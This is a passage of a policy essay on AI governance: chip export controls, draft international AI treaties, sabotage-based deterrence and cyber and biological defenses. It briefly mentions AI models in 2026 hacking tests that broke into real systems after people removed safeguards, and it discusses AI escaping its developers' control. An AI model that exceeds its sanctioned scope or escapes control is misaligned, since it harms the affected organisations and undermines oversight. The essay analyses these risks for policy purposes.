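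The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington would be giving up a lead of several years in the hope of slowing Huawei later.

Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls on chips probably increase demand for Huawei's products, but separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. As long as those separate controls hold, Huawei can't meet most of the extra demand. If China learns to make its own machines and memory, Huang's argument will become much stronger, and a regulator that had relied on chip controls will need another way to influence Chinese developers.

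### The defense bill

Congress may soon write several of these controls into law. On December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave negotiators the last approval they needed to add three bills to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act contains the tracking requirement. The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened it slightly to let those companies keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the rental of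 computing power, has passed the House separately.

None of the three is law yet. Both houses still have to pass the defense bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. A year ago Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the bill before the final vote. Even if the Match Act survives, it depends heavily on the governments of the Netherlands and Japan, where the machines come from. American officials would have to negotiate with those allies before the administration imposed the controls on their companies directly.

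## Agreements between states, and those that stay out

Chip controls already depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments, and only the Chinese government can tell a Chinese lab how to train its models. A national regulator therefore needs other governments to do much of what it can't. Governments have tried before to control dangerous technologies together, and both supporters and critics of AI regulation cite the results.

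### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others promise not to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise.

The checks work much like a bank audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors visit, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with what the government declared. They seal the containers and leave cameras to record between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it tries to visit often enough to notice a loss of that size before anyone could make the plutonium into a bomb.

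In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because bombs are expensive and allies such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead. Koonin thinks nonproliferation succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular countries. But without inspections, they would have known much less about which countries to press.

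Iraq, North Korea and Libya got around nuclear non-proliferation controls in different ways. Iraq let inspectors visit the sites it had declared and worked on enriching uranium in secret. The inspectors discovered how far the work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA has since asked countries to let inspectors visit undeclared sites too, and most have agreed. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. Western governments seized a shipment of the parts in October 2003, and Libya gave up its program two months later.

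Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but they did not stop North Korea from building more bombs.

### Chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors watched the destruction and also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make the ingredients.

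Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but appears to have left much out of its declaration. It joined a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017 and for several chlorine attacks. No treaty can ban chlorine outright, because people need it to purify drinking water. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the convention's inspection agency said that Syria might have more than 100 suspect sites, far more than Assad had declared.

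In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, though critics of treaties sometimes cite the attack. Its inspectors visit declared stocks, so they wouldn't have found the cult's laboratory anyway. The Japanese police might have, since they had detected traces of sarin near the cult's compound months earlier. The convention now requires each member to make private production of chemical weapons a crime, so it relies on national police to deal with groups like Aum. The cult had its own chemical plant, trained chemists and a great deal of money and still produced only impure sarin, whereas a group that downloads a dangerous AI model has much less to build.

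### Encryption

The American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s is a much better precedent for Koonin's argument. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only weak versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

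Anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

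All the claims in the objection came true here. The law failed to stop the people it was aimed at, and it left American companies selling a worse product than their foreign rivals. Some of the work moved abroad, and officials who relied on the controls were less safe than they thought.

### What an inspector can count

The nuclear controls worked better mainly because a bomb needs a scarce material that takes a large plant to make. Inspectors can weigh the material, and nobody can copy it. Encryption needed only a program and an ordinary computer. Chemical weapons fall between the two, since many factories could make them but nobody can send them over the internet.

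| | What it takes | Can people copy it freely? | What an inspector can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No | Material and plants |
| Chemical weapons | Chemicals, some with ordinary uses | No | Declared stocks and factories |
| Strong encryption | Software and any computer | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | No | Chips, buildings and power |
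| Running a stolen or published model | The weights and far fewer chips | Yes, apart from the chips | Chips, if there are enough of them |

Controlling AI is therefore like controlling nuclear weapons before a model exists, and like controlling encryption afterwards. Inspectors can check compliance with a treaty on training because a dangerous model takes many chips to train, at least until better methods let a country train one on a few hundred. A treaty on who may possess a published model would probably fail, as the encryption rules did.

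### An inspection agency, with chips as the reward

Belfield, whose chip register came up in the previous section, would copy two parts of the nuclear system. One is an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA. Each member country would license or supervise its own developers, and the agency would set common standards and check that members apply them. Like the IAEA, it would also help members use the technology.

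The agency would grow slowly, at first doing little more than comparing companies' published safety policies with what outside testers find. Later it might monitor chips remotely, and eventually its inspectors would visit the largest data centers. Belfield notes that the IAEA began with research reactors and small power plants and didn't agree on its model rules for inspections until more than a decade after its founding. This history suggests that a strong agency can develop from a modest start, but that pace may be too slow for AI, given that the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

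Domestic companies could also block inspections. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after signing it. Belfield suggests that inspectors in data centers could check a random sample of chips for tampering without looking at what the chips are computing.

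The other part is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give countries a reason to join. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the newest chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule about nuclear material. If a rich Gulf state wanted 50,000 chips but refused inspectors, neither Nvidia nor any other company in a member country could sell it the chips. The state could buy them if it later accepted inspections and passed.

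Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to agree at the start. A country that bought chips and then expelled the inspectors would fall behind within a few years, because chips go out of date. But it could still train any model its old chips could handle.

Conditional trade has worked before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those gases with non-members, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Joining was cheap because industry had found affordable substitutes. For a country to join an AI agreement, following the safety rules would have to be less of a burden than going without the chips, and that depends on how strict the rules are.

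Belfield admits that countries might resent a club that decides who may have advanced technology, as many resent the nuclear treaty. In 2024 he also thought chip smuggling was small in scale. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, which is a serious problem for any agreement that punishes outsiders by denying them chips.

China is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, because of US-Chinese rivalry and fears of Chinese espionage. It would leave out the one outsider that can already train models close to the frontier. He points out that his agreement would at least offer China a way to buy chips again, which blanket export controls don't. But Washington weakened that offer when it agreed to sell China the H200 chip for a share of the revenue, without asking for inspections.

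### A treaty that starts with the United States and China

The fullest draft of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They presented a shorter version in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

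The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, planned a run 300 times over that limit. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including downloaded ones, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

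To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chip factories would also have inspectors, so that new chips go straight to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A group of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

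Enforcement is hardest for medium-sized clusters. The four researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips in one place. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the fairly optimistic chip speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned level in 12 days. The same cluster would need almost 10 years to complete Halden's run. The treaty would therefore be much better at preventing a secret frontier model than at enforcing its own limit. The researchers hope to catch smaller projects through sales records, interviews with technicians, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

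The draft also bans some research, probably its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor groups of five chips instead of 16 after one year, single chips before the end of the third, and soon home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits useful. Koonin would reply that the methods are already in the open literature, and the encryption controls show how hard it is to stop ideas from spreading. The draft relies on there being few people who can do frontier research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Their governments would stay in touch with them, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

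The United States and China would have most of the power, as the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. If the council suspected a secret site, it could call a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it, though no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years.

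Each power would also use its own satellites and spies, and neither could interfere with the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other in a similar way in the 1970s, after Soviet objections to inspectors had held up agreement for years.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this treaty doesn't exist, so they describe how countries might build up to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports about their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before very large training runs. After these steps, they would test ways of monitoring chips and negotiate limits. Each step would be useful even if the countries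 never took the next one, which is an advantage over a treaty that requires every commitment at once.

### When a country refuses

Belfield's plan does little to a country that stays out except deny it chips. The other draft goes much further, starting with a ban on selling non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Given credible evidence that a country was working toward superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers.

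A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters when it left. If it kept them, it would face the same measures as any other country outside the treaty. The draft cites North Korea as the reason for these terms.

Under the draft, any unauthorized training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that trained a large medical model without permission could therefore, in theory, become a military target, although the coalition can approve exceptions for safe uses. Members also promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but non-members, who are the most likely targets, have made no such promise.

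Sabotage and force have a mixed record against weapons programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger program that it hid better. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, wrecked around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again within a year. Such attacks can delay a program, which may help if people use the time to fix the flaws that a dangerous model could exploit, but they may also convince a government that it needs the weapon.

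Bombing a data center might set a country back further than bombing a centrifuge hall, because most countries can't make replacement chips. But North Korea has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it may have no large data center to hit. Force is also useless against a model that the country has already copied to a few machines.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

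Suppose China learns that an American company is close to a system that would give the United States lasting dominance. China might spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training run, then attack the data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the two countries are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make the threats clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

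Threatening to sabotage AI projects is an appealing way to deal with countries that stay out of agreements, because a country doesn't have to sign anything to be deterred. But hostile governments could make the same threat. The leader in AI has the most to lose from sabotage, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also has an important weakness. During the Cold War, each side could detect a missile launch within minutes and could still retaliate after being hit. With AI, a government has to act before its rival succeeds, and it may not know how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that governments could easily miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one.

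Suppose, for illustration, that a country watches 100 large foreign projects and one of them is a real attempt at dominance. Its spies recognize a real attempt 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of harmless projects. On average, they will flag 0.9 real projects and about five harmless ones. If the government sabotaged every flagged project, about 85% of its targets would be harmless, and their owners would have good reason to retaliate. If it waited for better evidence, it might be too late to stop the real attempt.

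Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that the idea could encourage preventive attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes how such an attack might come about. He compares the American lead in AI with the country's monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to move first, most obviously against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. China might do so without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

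Inspections would reduce the danger by giving each side better evidence about what the other is doing, so deterrence still needs verification. Without an agreement, each government has to rely on its spies for the same information, and it may have only days to decide whether they are right.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House named the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details.

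Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. Most of the estimates discussed earlier put the lead at six to nine months. If Trump believes his figure, he should have more room to negotiate than those estimates suggest, but he cited the lead as a reason not to share anything.

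Treasury Secretary Bessent had more specific hopes for the November talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on November 10 that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Such a channel would have been useful after the summer's break-ins, because a government that finds an AI agent attacking its hospitals needs to know quickly whether another country is attacking it or a test has gone wrong.

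Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't specify them. It also reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. The Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centers took effect the same day.

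Bessent announced the most concrete result on CNBC the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, reporting only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

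*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. A promise like this is easy to make because nobody can check it. An inspector looking at a drone could not tell whether a person would approve its next strike, and an engineer could change the software in minutes. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that agreement had no inspections either.

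Measured against the stages that Scher and colleagues describe, the two countries have made part of the joint declaration and promised a channel between officials. They haven't publicly agreed to report training runs to each other, count chips or let anyone inspect a data center. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Should the great powers go first?

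Scher and colleagues base the case for starting with the United States and China on how long a pause would last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could use that time to bring others in by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. Few governments could ignore them both, since they hold most of the computing power behind frontier AI.

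Ferguson makes a similar argument. He wants the two countries to reach an arms control agreement and use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop other countries from getting models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He wrote that in June, and the best open-weight models may already be almost as good as Mythos at hacking. A nonproliferation agreement might now have to start with more capable models, and that starting point rises with each month of delay.

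He also thinks China has a reason to negotiate now. The Soviet Union wasn't ready to limit nuclear weapons until it had roughly caught up, but he argues that China should want limits because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Being behind could also make China less willing to negotiate, since it may suspect that an agreement would fix its rival's lead in place, especially if Washington keeps its chip controls. Chinese negotiators would probably want chips in return, and American officials would have to decide how much to concede for inspections.

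Nuclear history gives this approach partial support. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and most countries joined. But France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though both Washington and Beijing opposed it. However, it could make plutonium in its own reactor, while it can't make advanced AI chips. An AI agreement between the United States and China might therefore constrain small countries better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, as long as dangerous models still need large numbers of chips and nobody publishes their weights.

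Koonin doubts that a broad agreement could last, because he expects countries to break promises that become burdensome. He would seek only narrow agreements on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Few people have a legitimate use for any of these, so a ban would do little harm. He would model the agreements on the chemical weapons treaty and the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

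Koonin's advice about what governments might sign soon is sensible, and the November talks fit it fairly well. But his own argument about verification counts against some of his examples. A limit on frontier training would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because it depends on chips and buildings rather than on software that nobody can see. The chemical weapons treaty isn't very narrow either, since its inspectors visit civilian factories in many countries. It has lasted partly because governments tolerate those visits and most didn't much want the weapons. The United States and China both want better AI, and Koonin is right that this makes a limit on training much harder to agree on.

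The choice also depends on which danger a government fears most. If it mainly fears that another country will use AI to design a virus, a narrow ban covers the right activity, though secret work would be hard to find. A narrow ban would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control, because the developer might never have intended a prohibited use. A government that mainly fears this needs some influence over how its rivals train their models, which it can get only through negotiation or sabotage.

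## Defenses against systems that no regulator stopped

Some dangerous systems will probably exist whatever regulators and diplomats achieve. People can still reduce the harm, for instance by repairing the software that such a system would attack. Koonin and Bengio both want much more of this work, though they disagree about whether it can replace limits on AI development.

Koonin compares these defenses to civil defense. He would protect power grids and other essential systems against AI attacks, build the capacity to detect and counter hostile AI, and secure the weights of American models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of Institute for Progress proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that good defenses would also reduce the need for restrictions. It says the government might not have restricted Claude Fable after its release if software had been more secure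 at the start of 2026 and experts could have patched it quickly.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can give a strong model to the people who protect important software before releasing it to everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it thought was too easy to misuse for a general release. On April 7, 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model to search their own software for flaws. In June it invited about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

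The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By the end of July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

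Outsiders can't check most of these findings, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

Early access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access. Security teams and open-source maintainers can apply for the first, which covers work such as analyzing malware. Only organizations can apply for the second, which allows authorized practice attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of that group.

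Washington can also cut off other countries' defenders from the models they use. The Commerce Department first relaxed its June restriction on Mythos 5 only for approved American institutions and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. A regulator that restricts a model to keep it from attackers may also take it away from hospitals and utilities in allied countries.

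### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

After a model finds a software flaw, somebody has to confirm it, report it, and write and publish a fix, which every user then has to install. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps.

The delay is worst in open-source software, which anyone may reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

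The gap has since grown. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examines Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In early November, the ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, up 15 from September. The ledger may undercount fixes. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while the ledger showed 202. But even twice as many fixes would be a small fraction of the findings.

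Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical in severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Garrity's employer also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. He could be right, but a program that repaired flaws before attackers found them would produce the same low number.

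Repairs go much faster when the people looking for flaws own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so the speed of repairs seems to depend more on having people with the time and authority to make them than on the strength of the model. Even so, Glasswing's large partners have also fallen behind on repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches by October for over 135,000 flaws, though one patch can fix several.

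Other people's models are finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. If friendly researchers can rediscover a flaw, criminals can too. For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will therefore shorten the wait between telling the maintainer about a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

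A volunteer who receives ten serious reports on the same day and spends two weeks fixing each in turn will have fixed only two when the other eight become public. Anthropic says it will agree on a workable pace before sending large batches, include a patch where it can, and allow more time for critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline helps defenders if attackers would have found the flaws within the month anyway, but otherwise it reveals eight unpatched flaws to them.

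### The US clearinghouse

The US government launched its own effort, Gold Eagle, on July 14. In his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump had told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a tool that checks AI-generated vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones to an existing federal system for coordinating with software makers.

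If 40 people with AI scanners find the same flaw in a program that banks use, its maintainer might get 40 emails. A good clearinghouse would send one, then tell the banks when the patch was ready. Katie Moussouris, who specializes in this kind of coordination, said that would have "real value if it is executed well." But in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she warned that the Carnegie Mellon University group that handles the reports has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches already arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, so even a short queue would give attackers more time. A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for foreign spies.

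Taking part is voluntary, and companies have reasons not to. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. When Gold Eagle started, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on September 30, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The government doesn't appear to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the clearinghouse has sped up repairs.

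Lightwell, a private clearinghouse that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started in June, has fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The companies say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Their engineers write the fixes and adapt them to old versions that customers still run, which a service that only sorts reports can't do. Early users include Goldman Sachs and Visa, but a rural hospital is much less likely to be able to afford the service.

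### Detecting and tracing attacks

A defender who notices an intruder quickly can limit the damage. Quick detection takes detailed logs and people or software to watch them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Security companies say AI has cut investigations from hours to minutes. In a 2024 IBM study, organizations that used AI heavily in security lost over $2 million less per breach on average, though they may also be more careful in other ways.

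Tracing an attack is harder. Hugging Face announced its July break-in before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI later came forward, which a criminal gang wouldn't do. A company that sells access to a model can match an attack to a customer's account, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model. No system yet pools data from internet, cloud, financial and security companies to follow one campaign across thousands of targets, but Fist and colleagues want those companies to create one.

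### Screening DNA orders

Somebody who wants to build a virus with a model's advice still needs genetic material, and the easiest way to get it is to order DNA from a company. The company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening happens before the customer has anything dangerous, so it doesn't have to keep up with a spreading disease. Koonin also uses it as the template for narrow agreements on the most dangerous uses of AI, partly because governments can intervene through the suppliers.

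In tests, the screening has missed much of what it was meant to catch. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped their disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins.

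Companies also need to tell each other about suspicious orders. If each one rejects 90% of disguised orders but tells no one, an attacker who tries ten companies has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the DNA from at least one. This assumes the companies' mistakes are independent, which is less true if they all use the same software. If the first company to reject an order calls the police, the attacker may not get to try all ten.

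Fist and colleagues want Congress to require American DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Such a law would mostly stop individuals and small groups, since a hostile state can make DNA in its own laboratories. Koonin himself warns that AI is weakening screening, because models could design dangerous sequences that no database contains.

### Using AI against AI

An AI attack can move through a network faster than people can respond, so defenders will want AI that responds by itself. AI has had some early successes in defense. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google had it fixed before the attackers could use it. Mythos Preview helped one of Anthropic's partner banks stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Britain is planning a "Cyber Shield" of cooperating AI agents, some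 to search for weaknesses and others to defend systems in real time.

An organization must let the AI act without asking to use this speed. Suppose a hospital's defensive AI reviews a million events a day and wrongly disconnects a machine after one in every 100,000. It would make ten mistakes a day, some of which could affect patients. The hospital would probably require a person to approve each action, which would remove much of the speed.

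Bengio accepts that AI could defend people against misused or rogue AI, but he thinks this probably requires safe and aligned AI, and far more research on how to build it. The models involved in the break-ins of summer 2026 were carrying out hacking tests similar to those defenders run on their own networks every week, which supports his view. Woodward and Rogoyski put more blame on the people who removed safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. If they are right, defenders can avoid some accidents by confining their AI properly, without waiting for a better model.

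### What a regulator can add

Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back. Another company might not, especially if a rival is about to release something similar, so a regulator could require companies to give defenders early access.

Trump's June order is only a partial defense. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no minimum for how long hospitals, banks and utilities then get with the model before its public release, and it rules out a mandatory license.

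A team that needs two weeks to fix each serious flaw could fix one in 14 days and six in 90. But waiting stops helping once outsiders have an equally good model. Open-weight models have recently taken six or seven months to match the best closed ones at hacking. A 90-day wait is shorter than that, but a two-year wait would leave many defenders without a tool that criminals could already download. A regulator could set the wait for each model by comparing the model with what outsiders have, and end the wait early if defenders weren't using the time.

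Incident reports, which the FRONTIER Act would require within 72 hours, can also help if the regulator passes them on. If a model has broken into one company through a flaw in common software, other users of that software need to know the same day. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also require companies to report on models they use only internally if those models show, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Defenders could then prepare for a new ability before anyone sold it.

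Some of the most useful rules don't concern AI companies. Since September 2026 the European Union has required makers of connected products to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

### Cheap attacks and single failures

Many attacks succeed because organizations have long neglected basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services that should not have been open to the internet. Careful organizations can still keep such attackers out, but a town water company may run a control system so old that nobody makes patches for it.

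Attacking is also cheap. In the British tests, a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. If a gang attacked 10,000 small organizations at that price and one in 200 paid a ransom of £50,000, the gang would spend £650,000 and take in £2.5 million. The average organization would lose £250 in ransom, so it would have little reason to spend £10,000 on protection, even if an attack would harm its patients or customers far more than the organization itself.

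Criminals can already download capable AI models, but defenders can sometimes protect thousands of systems with one repair. Fist and colleagues suggest using AI to translate old open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents several common kinds of flaw. They hope to secure the most important software this way before 2030.

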